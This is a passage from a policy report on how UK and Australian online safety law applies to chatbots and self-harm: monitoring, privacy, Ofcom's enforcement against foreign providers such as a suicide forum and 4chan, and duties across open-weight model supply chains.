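Calling the police on the basis of an automatic alert alone is very hard to defend. If 12% of alerts are correct, about seven in eight police visits would go to someone who had shown no signs of planning. If 57% are correct, more than four in ten would. Even a correct alert means only that a user wrote something about planning or intent, not that they are in immediate danger, and an unexpected visit could frighten or endanger someone who is already distressed. A provider should probably involve the emergency services only after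 a trained person has read the conversation and found an imminent threat to life.

OpenAI has chosen responses between these extremes. ChatGPT notifies parents who have linked their child's account if it detects a risk of serious self-harm. In February, OpenAI said it would let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar notifications.

### Privacy and deterrence

Rei-Anderson's warning about privacy applies to any duty to look for disclosures. People tell chatbots things they have not told their doctor. If a company keeps a record of who seemed suicidal, that record could leak, a court could demand it, or it could be wrong.

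Supporters of monitoring can reply that a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they also used people's past conversations to fine-tune their models, so their users' privacy was already limited for commercial reasons. An automatic check that triggers a helpline message and then discards the result adds little intrusion, but storing the result or showing the conversation to an employee adds much more.

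Chatbots need some memory to handle the hard cases. For example, a user may mention a plan on Monday and ask an apparently innocent question about medicines on Thursday. ChatGPT therefore keeps short notes about earlier warning signs, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy (OpenAI). That is a good score for a summary, but some users will presumably have an inaccurate note about their mental state and no easy way to know.

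The second objection is that monitoring deters people from speaking. One of the Samaritans' advisers with lived experience said that therapy was expensive and NHS waiting lists very long, so a chatbot felt more accessible. Someone in that position who expects an alert to reach a parent or the police may say nothing, and so get neither comfort nor a referral. A teenager who moves to an app with no safeguards could end up worse off.

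The counterargument is that the deterrent effect of an alert depends on what it leads to. A helpline message doesn't notify anyone else, and an adult who chooses a trusted contact has agreed to the notification. Parents who get ChatGPT's alerts cannot read the conversation, according to eSafety's guide to the product. This protection is limited, because the alert itself reveals what the child may most want to hide, sometimes to the parent causing the distress.

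People in Britain also disagree about whether the Online Safety Act requires providers to look for illegal content at all. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft bill, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that the Act requires proactive systems and that Ofcom is wrong to deny this. Under Canada's new bill, services expressly have no duty to scan proactively. The question is easier for chatbots in one respect, because a provider that checks its model's replies is inspecting its own product rather than other people's correspondence. Such checks would stop much harmful output but would not reveal every disclosure.

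### Children's exposure since the British duties began

Ofcom published its first statutory report on content harmful to children, *Report on content harmful to children*, in October 2026. It found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered such content during the first nine months of the children's safety duties, which began in July 2025.

In earlier Ofcom research, that proportion was 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds over four weeks, according to CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026). Exposure to suicide and self-harm content had stayed level or increased (Our Safer Schools, 2026).

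EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) points out that the measure counts how many children saw something harmful, not how often. A girl who used to see ten pro-anorexia posts a day and now sees one a week would still count as exposed. But Ofcom also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe, so there is little reason to assume a large improvement that the measure missed. Lai's *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (2026), written for the charity Internet Matters in July, did find some evidence of positive change.

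When the Lords committee's chair raised the finding, Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Culture Secretary, said the lack of change might mean the rules were keeping pace with a growing number of harms. He also thought Ofcom could use its existing powers more fully. Professor Lorna Woods, who helped develop the idea of a duty of care, said it was too early to judge, because the codes had taken time to arrive and enforcement was only beginning.

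The finding is weak evidence of whether similar duties would work for chatbots. Ofcom identified personalised feeds as a common route to harmful content, and Our Safer Schools reports that 35% of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered it while scrolling, compared with 1% who had searched for it. A standalone chatbot has no feed, and the duties did not apply to it during those nine months. A chatbot provider also controls the model that writes the replies and can change those replies more directly than a social network can change what its users post.

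The finding gives reason to doubt that a legal duty will quickly reduce the harmful content children see. It also shows why regulators should measure exposure to harmful chatbot replies before new duties begin. In the Australian survey, 3% of children who had used an assistant or companion said it had suggested that doing something that might hurt them was okay. If Ofcom asked British children the same question now and again after the planned duties took effect, it could at least tell whether the figure had changed.

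## Whether enforcement reaches providers abroad

Most of the best-known chatbots come from American companies, and small companion apps can come from anywhere. Whether a country's rules protect its residents from a foreign chatbot depends on whether the law covers the service, whether the regulator can make an order against the provider, and whether the order changes anything for users. Ofcom has had little trouble with coverage or with issuing fines, but it has collected almost none of the money.

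### When the law covers a foreign service

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services with links to the country, wherever their providers are. It has no country-of-origin rule, as Taylor Wessing's *4chan and KiwiFarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) points out, so a company cannot reply that it answers only to the regulator at home. According to Ofcom, a user-to-user or search service has a link if it meets any one of these tests:

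- it has a significant number of UK users
- the UK is one of its target markets, or the only one
- people in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them

The Act doesn't define a "significant number" of UK users. If a provider thinks it has too few, Ofcom expects it to be able to explain why. Ofcom counts users in the UK whether or not they have registered. A service's design, promotion and revenue can all indicate that the UK is a target market, so a companion app that advertises to British students would probably count as targeting the UK even if it had few users there.

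The harm test does not apply to a service that the Act covers only because its provider publishes pornography. A foreign app that sends explicit pictures to 50 people in the UK without trying to attract them probably lacks the link to the UK that the Act requires, however poor its age checks are. If the app also let users publish characters, it would be a user-to-user service and the harm test could apply.

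Harm can give a foreign user-to-user service a link with the UK only if the harm comes from users' content. Ofcom considers a user-made character's replies to be user-generated content. If a court disagreed, dangerous replies could not by themselves give a foreign character site a link with the UK.

Ministers plan a narrower test for the AI services they bring into regulation under section 216A. According to the UK government, a foreign service will have a link only if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its illegal AI-generated content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The number of users and the target market would not establish a link on their own. A poorly filtered companion app with 500 British users might therefore be covered, while a well-filtered foreign assistant for accountants with 200,000 might not. ChatGPT would probably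 meet the test because even rare failures add up among millions of users.

This test works poorly for self-harm. A reply that encourages suicide is illegal only if somebody's intent can be inferred, which is often impossible with a chatbot. Unless ministers change the intent requirement for chatbots, a provider could argue that its replies, though dangerous, are mostly not illegal content, and that its service therefore has no link with the UK.

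Australia has a much lower threshold. Its Online Safety Act 2021 exempts a website or app because of its location only if nobody in Australia can access any of its material, so a single Australian user is enough to bring it under the Act. The codes then set duties according to risk. The foreign app with 50 British users would have no duties in Britain, but with 50 Australian users it would need an age check for its explicit pictures.

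### Information notices and fines

Ofcom usually begins with an information notice, a legally binding demand for documents or answers. Ignoring one is itself a breach, so Ofcom can fine a provider for refusing to reply even if it has proved nothing about the provider's content. Australia's eSafety has a similar power, and the four companion services it questioned in October 2025 all answered.

If Ofcom suspects a breach, it issues a provisional decision and gives the provider a chance to respond. A final decision can combine a fine with required changes, a deadline and daily penalties. When Ofcom fined the pornography provider AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks, it gave the company 72 hours to install better ones or pay £1,000 a day. A year of those penalties would total £365,000, much less than the fine, so they put little pressure on a company making money from the breach.

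The maximum penalties are far higher than anything Ofcom has imposed so far.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Australian codes | A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
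| EU AI Act, failing to disclose AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's AI companion law | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | No fixed maximum; injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The British percentage cap exceeds £18 million only for companies with revenue above £180 million. For a small companion app, £18 million could be more than it will ever earn, and a fine that large would probably make it close or disappear rather than pay.

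The EU also makes foreign companies easier to reach. The Digital Services Act requires a covered provider with no establishment in the EU to appoint a legal representative there, whom regulators can hold liable. Britain's Online Safety Act has no such requirement, so Ofcom may have to begin by finding out who runs a site.

### How much Ofcom has collected

Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, told a Lords committee in a letter of 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

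Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a Commons committee two weeks later. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political site Guido Fawkes, which reported that companies had paid two of eleven fines, four of the sites had blocked UK users and three were still running unchanged. Eleven is evidently the number of providers, not fines. The other two providers had not paid and may have changed their services.

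If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can collect a fine fairly simply by getting a court judgment and, if necessary, sending bailiffs. If the company has none, Griffiths explains, Ofcom may need foreign police forces or private specialists to find people and assets to pursue, and a foreign court has to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have incorporated in places where they need to disclose very little about themselves.

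Griffiths says most of Ofcom's early cases concern small, risky services, the vast majority of them overseas, and he expects larger companies to pay more often. That seems likely for OpenAI or Google, which have British staff and customers to lose. The poor collection rate is therefore weak evidence of how the companies behind the biggest assistants would respond to a fine, but much stronger evidence for the obscure companion apps that tend to have the weakest safeguards.

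Payment is also a poor measure of whether a service has become safer. On 4 September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request, and the site brought in age checks. The company cannot be one of the two providers that had paid by October, because those two owed £135,000 between them, though it had had only a month to pay. Age checks matter more for children's safety than the money does, but a provider that learns it can ignore a fine has less reason to worry about the next one.

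### The chatbot and image-generator cases

By mid-January 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into 94 sites and apps. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* describes two that involve chatbots, one into X over Grok and one into Novi Ltd over joi.com.

Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) concerns two suspected breaches. Novi may have lacked highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography, and may have failed to assess in writing whether children could access the service. Ofcom opened the case on 15 January 2026, and it was still open in June. Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision since.

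Britain accounted for between 1.5% and 4.6% of joi.com's users worldwide in late 2025. That could easily be a significant number of people under the Act, but it is a small part of Novi's market. If age checks threatened to drive away many customers, Novi might find it cheaper to leave Britain than to install the checks.

Another AI service did leave the UK. On 20 November 2025 Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech Ltd £50,000 because its site Undress.cc, which makes fake nude images from photographs, had no highly effective age checks. It added £5,000 for not complying with an information request. The company had blocked UK IP addresses soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took this into account when setting the fine.

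The block protects British children from seeing the site's images, but does much less for people in Britain whose photographs end up on the site. Someone abroad can still upload a picture of a woman in Leeds, and the resulting image can reach her colleagues by email.

The table covers the main cases discussed here.

| Case | Chatbot? | Self-harm? | Fines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, over Grok | Yes | No | None by mid-October 2026 | Investigation continuing |
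| Novi, joi.com | Yes | No | None announced | No decision announced |
| Itai Tech, Undress.cc | No, an image generator | No | £55,000 | Provider blocked UK addresses |
| Overseas suicide forum | No | Yes | £950,000 | Provider blocked UK addresses |
| 4chan | No | No | Up to £546,000 | Refused to pay |

Two of these cases concern chatbots and another concerns self-harm, but none concerns both. Ofcom has not yet tested in an enforcement case whether a chatbot's words can be illegal suicide content, or what a provider abroad must do about them. When eSafety demanded information from the four companion services, it asked about self-harm but did not accuse any of them of a breach.

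### Orders against other companies

A regulator that can't reach a provider may be able to reach the companies the provider depends on. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures. One kind of order requires companies such as payment processors, advertising networks and search engines to stop serving the provider in the UK. The other requires internet access providers or app stores to block or restrict access to the service.

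These orders might work better against companion apps than against forums. A volunteer-run forum may need only a server and a domain name, whereas a companion app usually sells subscriptions and often relies on Apple's and Google's stores to find users and take payments. Its provider may ignore a British judgment, but it would immediately lose its income from the country if it could no longer take British card payments.

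To get a full order, Ofcom must show a court that the breach is continuing. A serious risk or an unpaid fine is not enough. Griffiths adds that an interim order requires evidence that a breach is likely, which in practice means nearly as much evidence as a full order. Ofcom's longest case shows how much the continuing-breach requirement matters.

### The suicide forum

Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act on 9 April 2025, into a forum outside the UK where people discuss suicide. Ofcom does not name the forum, which had been linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK and mentioned in several coroners' reports, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Gulf News reports that the forum first argued that it did not have to act because it was based in the United States, and that Ofcom replied that the Act applied anyway.

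On 1 July 2025 the forum began blocking visitors with UK internet addresses. The page they saw included a message promoting ways around the block, which the forum removed after Ofcom contacted it. Under the policy in Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), a provider may block UK users instead of protecting them, but it must maintain the block consistently and not encourage people to avoid it. Ofcom will then consider whether further action would make people in the UK safer.

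In November 2025, the charity Samaritans found that the suicide forum was still available in Britain through a "mirror site" under another domain name. Ofcom (2025) verified the evidence and made the case a priority, and by 7 November the mirror was also unavailable to UK users. By early March 2026 Ofcom had issued a provisional decision, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* (2026).

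Ofcom issued its final decision on 13 May and fined the provider £950,000. Despite the block, registered users could still log in from Britain without a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a person appear to be in another country. Because of that access and the risk from the forum's content, Ofcom found that the forum was still linked to the UK. It ordered the provider to assess its risks, moderate illegal content and fix its reporting system by 28 May, and began preparing a court application in case the provider did not comply.

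On 20 July Ofcom announced that the forum had made changes that blocked access for the vast majority of UK users. Any further changes would affect users worldwide, which Ofcom said was beyond UK jurisdiction. Because there was no continuing breach, Ofcom could take no further legal action and could not apply for a court-ordered block.

Samaritans said it was extremely disappointed and questioned whether the Act was fit for purpose. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, said the decision would cost more lives, Bennett (2026) reports in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*. Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's enforcement director, replied that Ofcom had used its powers as fully as it could.

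Ofcom seems to be right about the law, but the result is odd. The provider took over a year to close the gaps in its block, and it could reopen the forum to Britain at any time. The two fines paid by October came to far less than £950,000, so the provider had not paid its fine by then. If the forum reopens, Ofcom will have to gather new evidence and show a continuing breach again, though it has promised to keep watching.

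### What Ofcom wants to change

Griffiths suggested to the Lords committee that courts be allowed to make pre-emptive orders against services that have left the UK but could easily return. Under the proposals, Ofcom could seek an order solely because a provider had not paid its fine, and would need only grounds to suspect a breach to seek an urgent interim order. Courts could also make "dynamic" orders that extend to new mirror sites without another hearing. As a further option, Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom itself require a provider to take interim action when there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

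Dynamic orders seem the easiest to justify, because without them a forum could evade a block by buying a new domain name. The power to seek orders over unpaid fines would make fines harder to ignore, but it could also lead to blocking a service in Britain that has since become safe, for example by installing good age checks. A court could avoid this by stopping payments to the provider first and blocking only providers that remain dangerous.

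Pre-emptive orders are harder to justify. They would have solved the forum problem, but they would also apply to a company that had lawfully chosen not to serve Britain. Parliament might limit the orders to services that have already broken the law or have let their blocks lapse.

### Australia's duties on app stores, search engines and hosts

Australia has less need to go to court because its codes place duties directly on app stores, search engines, hosting services and internet service providers. eSafety does not have to show that a particular chatbot has broken the law, or even find out who made it. App stores must keep children from downloading 18+ apps, and Apple and Google have businesses in Australia that they would not want to risk.

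App store rules can reach some services that fines do not, because even an anonymous company in a secretive jurisdiction needs a store listing if it wants its companion app to have a large audience on phones. But the protection depends on the app having the right rating, and it does not extend to web browsers. The search code can make a dangerous site harder to find but has no effect on the safety of its chatbot.

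### What a national block achieves

Anyone can get round these blocks with a VPN, which is the usual criticism of them, but the same is true of court-ordered blocks by internet access providers. The advantage of a court order is that it does not depend on the good faith of the service being blocked. A provider that runs its own block can keep access open to registered users, put up a mirror site or switch the block off at night, whereas a British broadband company has no reason to.

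Blocks are likely to help new visitors more than established ones, because using a VPN to get around them takes some effort. A person in distress who follows a link to a blocked page may give up, or talk to someone first, while a member who has visited every day for years will probably install the software. Ofcom says the forum's restrictions made people in the UK less likely to see harmful content. The size of the benefit is uncertain because nobody outside the forum can easily count how many members kept using it through a VPN.

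Unlike forums, most companion apps require an account, so a provider that wants to leave a country properly can block users by payment details, phone numbers or past locations as well as by internet address. Such checks could have closed the forum's loophole for registered users on the first day. A provider that wants to keep its customers can instead help them get around the block, as Chub AI did when it suggested a VPN to Australians. Under Ofcom's policy, a message like that would be a reason to pursue the case.

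Withdrawal can also hurt users. Somebody who has talked to the same character every evening for a year could lose it overnight, possibly without any referral to help. They may look for another companion, and the services that remain because they ignore the regulator may be worse than the one that left. These risks are a reason to give users notice and information about support, but not to leave a dangerous app alone. They also suggest that a regulator should prefer making a service safer to having it withdraw, if it can get either.

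A provider also loses little by leaving the UK. It can earn money from British users until Ofcom investigates, then block them and ignore the fine. Ofcom counted Itai Tech's withdrawal in the company's favour when it set the fine.

### 4chan's refusal and its lawsuit

The American message board 4chan neither answered Ofcom nor left the UK. In 2025 Ofcom asked for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. When 4chan refused, Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, with daily penalties that reached £6,000. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), Ofcom fined it another £520,000 in March 2026. Of that, £450,000 was for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 was over the risk assessment, and £20,000 was over its terms of service.

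On 27 August 2025, the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) quotes their claim that Ofcom meant to "deliberately undermine the First Amendment and American competitiveness". They also relied on constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* lists two more arguments: that Ofcom sent its demands by email instead of through the treaty between the two countries, and that Section 230, a US statute, protects websites from liability for what their users post.

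Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding any of this. Ofcom had claimed immunity as an arm of a foreign state (MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025)), and he agreed. The forums had argued that an exception for commercial activity applied, but he found that Ofcom was regulating, not doing business. According to Curcio, he wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

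US law may give providers strong protection against foreign penalties. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), the forums' lawyer, quotes the judge as noting that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. The judge cited a British libel judgment that an American court refused to enforce in 1995. He added that American courts do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties even when they are constitutional. These remarks do not bind a later court, but they give Ofcom little reason to seek enforcement in the US.

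Byrne calls this a defeat for Ofcom, and it is one as far as the fines are concerned, since Dawes accepted that foreign courts may at some point make them impossible to recover. But Ofcom won the lawsuit and can still ask a court to block 4chan in the UK. A court can order a block only if the breach is continuing, and 4chan's appears to be, because it has neither complied nor blocked British users. The suicide forum escaped such an order by blocking British users, so 4chan is more exposed to one.

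### The dispute over overreach

The American objection is sound at its core. A British regulator can demand documents from a company and fine it even if the company has no staff, servers or property in Britain and its material is lawful at home. If being accessible in Britain is enough to justify that, every website owes duties to every country with an internet connection. Few people in Britain would accept a Russian fine on a British newspaper because Russians could read its website. According to Smith, many American politicians see the British and EU laws as extraterritorial overreach, and the US ambassador has made similar complaints about Australia's duty of care.

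Regulators answer that they are concerned only with risks to people in their own countries. A company can keep its service unchanged everywhere else, and Ofcom says the company may choose to block UK users. The July announcement supports the regulators' answer, because Ofcom stopped where further changes would have affected users elsewhere, despite heavy criticism from bereaved families and charities.

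Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has tried to go further. In April 2024 it ordered X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked the video in Australia, but eSafety wanted it hidden worldwide, partly because Australians could still see it with a VPN. The following month a Federal Court judge, Geoffrey Kennett, refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide it worldwide, reasoning that the order would let an Australian regulator decide what people in other countries could see. eSafety dropped the case in June.

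The two sides disagree less about blocking than they appear to. Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block foreign sites within its borders. He thinks it would be wrong to use that right, but his client claims only the right not to help. They mainly disagree about whether a foreign company has to assess risks, answer questions and pay fines. These duties are the hardest for Ofcom to enforce against an unwilling company with no presence or assets in Britain. They are also the hardest to justify, because they burden the company in its own country.

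Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is right, most American companies have cooperated to some degree, which weakens his claim that the Act has no force in the United States. He would say their cooperation shows how well the threats work on companies that would have won in court.

Part of the free-speech argument is less certain for chatbots. Section 230 protects a website from liability for what other people write, but a chatbot company supplies the model that writes the replies, so the protection may not apply. In May 2025, at an early stage of the lawsuit over the American teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. California and New York require chatbot operators to respond to suicidal users, so an American company would find it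 harder to argue that a British duty to do the same offends American values. A court could still refuse to enforce a British penalty for breaching that duty.

Two bills before Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would affect foreign regulators' power over American companies. Byrne, who campaigns for one of them, says the GRANITE Act is meant to shield Americans from foreign censorship. He says both bills would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans they target sue them in federal court. Judge Contreras dismissed 4chan's lawsuit because of that immunity. Without it, an American companion app that received an information notice from Ofcom could sue Ofcom.

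## Whether the duties reach open-weight models

Ofcom and eSafety need a provider to act against. A company that runs its own model in its own app is easy to identify, even if it is hard to fine. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, several people may shape the chatbot a user talks to, and most of them have few or no duties under online safety law.

### From the developer to the user

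Suppose a company trains a language model and publishes it for download. A stranger fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples until it stops refusing requests, and uploads this "uncensored" version to a model-sharing site. A start-up downloads it, runs it on computers rented from a cloud company, and uses it to sell a companion app. One of the app's customers later downloads the same file and runs it at home.

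Each party involved in an open-weight chatbot affects what its users might read. The developer chose the training data and trained the model to refuse some requests, and the fine-tuner removed the refusals. The hosting site keeps the model file available, the cloud company supplies the processors, and the start-up writes the characters and decides whether to filter their replies. A customer who runs the model at home makes all the start-up's decisions himself.

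The *Online Safety Act 2023* places its duties on whoever controls the service. Under section 226, the provider of a user-to-user service is whoever controls who can use the part where people share content, and the provider of a search service is whoever controls the search engine's operations. If no organisation has that control, an individual can be the provider. Control over the model's weights does not count under either test. If the companion app lets users publish characters, the start-up is its provider, and the developer and the fine-tuner have no duties under the Act for what the characters write.

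| Party | UK Online Safety Act now | Planned UK regulations | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that only publishes weights | No duty for the model | Probably outside | Basic policies for its website |
| Fine-tuner | No duty | Probably outside | No duty unless he runs a service |
| Model-sharing site | User-to-user duties | Possible extra duties if visitors can run models on the site | Duties as a model distribution platform |
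| Cloud company | No duty for its customers' chatbots | Probably outside | Hosting code may apply to files it stores |
| Companion app | Only if it has search, sharing or pornography | Probably covered | Covered unless its controls are good enough |
| User at home | No duty | No duty | No duty |

A model-sharing site has duties under Britain's Online Safety Act because, like a forum with attachments, it lets users upload files that other users can download. This makes it a user-to-user service. The Act's definition of content includes data of any kind, so it covers model files as well as the descriptions and comments posted with them.

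The site's duties on illegal content apply to a file only if the file amounts to an offence. Uploading a general model does not legally count as encouraging suicide, even if users can get the model to encourage it, because the uploader normally has no such intention. A model description that urges people to starve themselves with the model's help could be illegal, because a person wrote it and may have intended readers to act on it.

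### What the British regulations could add

Section 216A lets ministers extend duties to AI services, which must be internet services that can generate content. A weights file generates nothing until somebody runs it, so a developer that only publishes weights does not provide an AI service. A model-sharing site does if it lets visitors try models in the browser. A cloud company that sells ready-made access to a model also does, but one that rents out bare machines probably does not.

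The power may reach further than this definition suggests. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers may amend the Online Safety Act "for or in connection with" reducing the risks from illegal AI-generated content, and the duties it lists are only examples. A minister could argue that a duty on developers or hosts serves that purpose. But the duties it lists for companies all fall on providers of AI services, and courts tend to take a narrow view of powers to amend Acts. The UK government justified the power by pointing to services that "only draw responses from their underlying model", which describes a running chatbot. A well-advised developer would probably challenge a wider duty.

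The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wanted the government to settle this in advance. According to Parallel Parliament, he asked for regulations that define control across the whole AI supply chain and require providers to give Ofcom their technical documentation. Section 216A does neither, though ministers could still try to do both in the regulations. The DCMS consultation announcement does not mention downloadable models.

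Offline products could become a bigger gap. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told MPs that the government's approach would capture "online AI chatbot toys such as Gabbo" (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026)). The word "online" matters because a teddy bear that sends a child's words to a company's server is part of an internet service, but one that runs a small open model on a chip inside it may not be, though the child would hear much the same conversation.

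### Australia's rules on distributing models

Australia named model-sharing sites in its rules more than two years before the British consultation opened. In November 2023, eSafety consulted on draft standards covering child sexual abuse and pro-terror material made with open-source software and generative AI, according to Medianet. The rules for websites and apps became eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). It took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*.

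eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines a model distribution platform as an online service that lets users upload machine learning models and has "a purpose that includes making available" such models. Both parts must apply. A developer's own download page does not qualify, because nobody else can upload to it. A site for sharing computer code could qualify if sharing models is one of its purposes, even a minor one. A general file-storage service probably does not, even if some customers keep models there.

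The Standard also has a category for high-impact generative AI. A service that can generate material stays out of this category if it has enough built-in controls to reduce the risk of "synthetic high impact" material, which Australia would rate X18+ or refuse to classify. eSafety's examples of services in the category are pornography generators and some "nudify" apps that lack effective controls to stop people using them on photographs of children.

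All websites and apps under the Standard must have policies against using them for class 1A or class 1B material. Platforms in the defined categories must generally let users report problems within the service. A user who finds a model made to produce child abuse images should therefore be able to report it to the site, which must have a rule against it.

These duties do little about self-harm because they cover class 1A and 1B material, which is mainly child sexual abuse, pro-terror content and extreme crime and violence, according to Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content*. A site could probably host a model fine-tuned as a pro-anorexia coach without breaching the Standard, unless the model's output was extreme enough to be unlawful. For ordinary self-harm material, Australia relies on the newer age-restricted codes. eSafety's factsheet on those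 codes lists services that may have to check ages, and sites that only distribute models are not among them.

The Standard will lapse when the new duty of care replaces it in late 2027. If Australia wants to keep specific duties on model-sharing sites, the rules and guidance under the new Act will have to include them.

### A commercial companion app on an open model

The start-up's app writes only text and has no search or sharing, so the UK places no duty on anyone for its conversations. If ministers extend the illegal content duties to standalone chatbots, the start-up will be the provider and will have to assess and reduce the risks, whoever trained the model.

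In Australia, the start-up must already rate the risk that children will generate self-harm material, unless its controls make that risk immaterial. An uncensored model will refuse almost nothing, so the start-up has to rely entirely on its own filters. eSafety can demand information from it and direct it to comply. If the start-up is abroad and ignores eSafety, the app stores' duties still partly protect children who look for the app on a phone.

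eSafety's findings on four companion services are some indirect evidence about who should carry the duty. The gaps in Nomi's filters, for example, extended to its own proprietary model. The findings do not compare open models with closed ones, so they cannot show that apps built on open weights are more dangerous. They do suggest that the choices of the company running the app matter a great deal, whoever made the model.

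Similarly, in the Canadian audit described earlier, Meta's chatbot blocked some conversations before they started. This blocking was probably done by the service around the model, so a start-up that downloaded only the weights would have to build its own.

### A hobbyist's bot for friends

If a student in the UK runs an open model on his own computer and lets a dozen friends talk to it, his duties under the Online Safety Act depend on how he connects them. If he adds the bot to a group on a messaging app, the messaging company is the provider, and it can treat the bot as another user because the company doesn't control the bot. If he builds a web page where each friend has a private chat with the bot, the Act does not cover the page.

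If the page shows everyone's conversations to the whole group, it is a user-to-user service and the student is its provider. He could argue that it has no significant number of UK users, but the duties would still apply if the UK is its only target market, as it arguably is. He would then have to assess the risk of illegal content in writing, even though the group is twelve people he knows.

Ofcom could demand the assessment, though it is hard to see why it would. eSafety would have as little reason to pursue an Australian student, even if his page technically counted as a generative AI service, because it targets systemic failures. The British regulations could avoid the problem, since ministers may exempt kinds of service or set thresholds. But a threshold based only on user numbers would be a mistake, because a bot built for a small group of people with eating disorders could do serious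 harm.

### A model-sharing site

A large model-sharing site has duties in both the UK and Australia, mostly about what people upload. In the UK it must assess the risk of illegal content and remove any it finds. In Australia it must have the policies and reporting tools required of a model distribution platform. Neither set of rules clearly requires it to test whether each model will praise a suicide plan.

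A regulator could ask a site that hosts open-weight models to remove a particular model, or to hide it from users in one country. Blocking the whole site over one model would be drastic, because researchers and software companies also use it. Removal does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name. Checking uploads against a list of banned files would catch exact copies, but a few minutes of further training produces a file that no longer matches.

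### A paid interface to an uncensored model

Some services sell direct access to a model and advertise that it refuses nothing. If the service only generates text privately and doesn't search the web, its operator currently has no duties under the UK Act. If it also generates pornographic images, the operator must check users' ages. The planned regulations are meant to cover standalone services like this, but an operator could still argue that it never intended to encourage anyone's suicide. Advertising a lack of refusals shows indifference to what the model generates, but the offences require intent.

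In Australia, an operator whose selling point is a lack of controls can hardly claim that its controls are good enough, so it will need age checks for restricted material.

Companies could abuse the Australian code's lighter treatment of enterprise services, which supply models to other businesses. A company that calls its customers "developers" but accepts anyone with a bank card would have a weak claim to that treatment.

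The fine-tuner who made the model uncensored has no online safety duty in either country unless he also runs a service. Action against the operator would remove one route to his model, but another operator could offer the same file the next day.

### A model on a home computer

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads an uncensored model, runs it entirely on his own gaming computer, and talks to it every night about wanting to die. The conversation involves no internet service, so the UK Act does not apply and section 216A could not easily reach it. The Australian codes do not apply either, because they bind companies, and eSafety notes that children face no penalties for seeing restricted material.

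When a child talks to a model running on his own device, a regulator can act only on what happened before the conversation began. It could act against the site that supplied the model or, in Australia, rely on an app store to stop him from downloading an 18+ app that runs models on a phone. Monitoring what people type on their own computers would be far more intrusive than anything either country requires, and it is hard to see how a law could limit it to people in danger. His parents, friends and school are better placed to notice if he is in danger.

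### The offences for image generators

The UK has gone further for images. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, such as fake nude photographs. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so a file of model weights can count. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

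The prosecution must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. This test would usually exclude a developer that releases a general image model for illustrators, but it would cover someone who fine-tunes the same model to undress women in photographs and names it accordingly. The defendant still has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to stop people from using it without the consent of the person shown.

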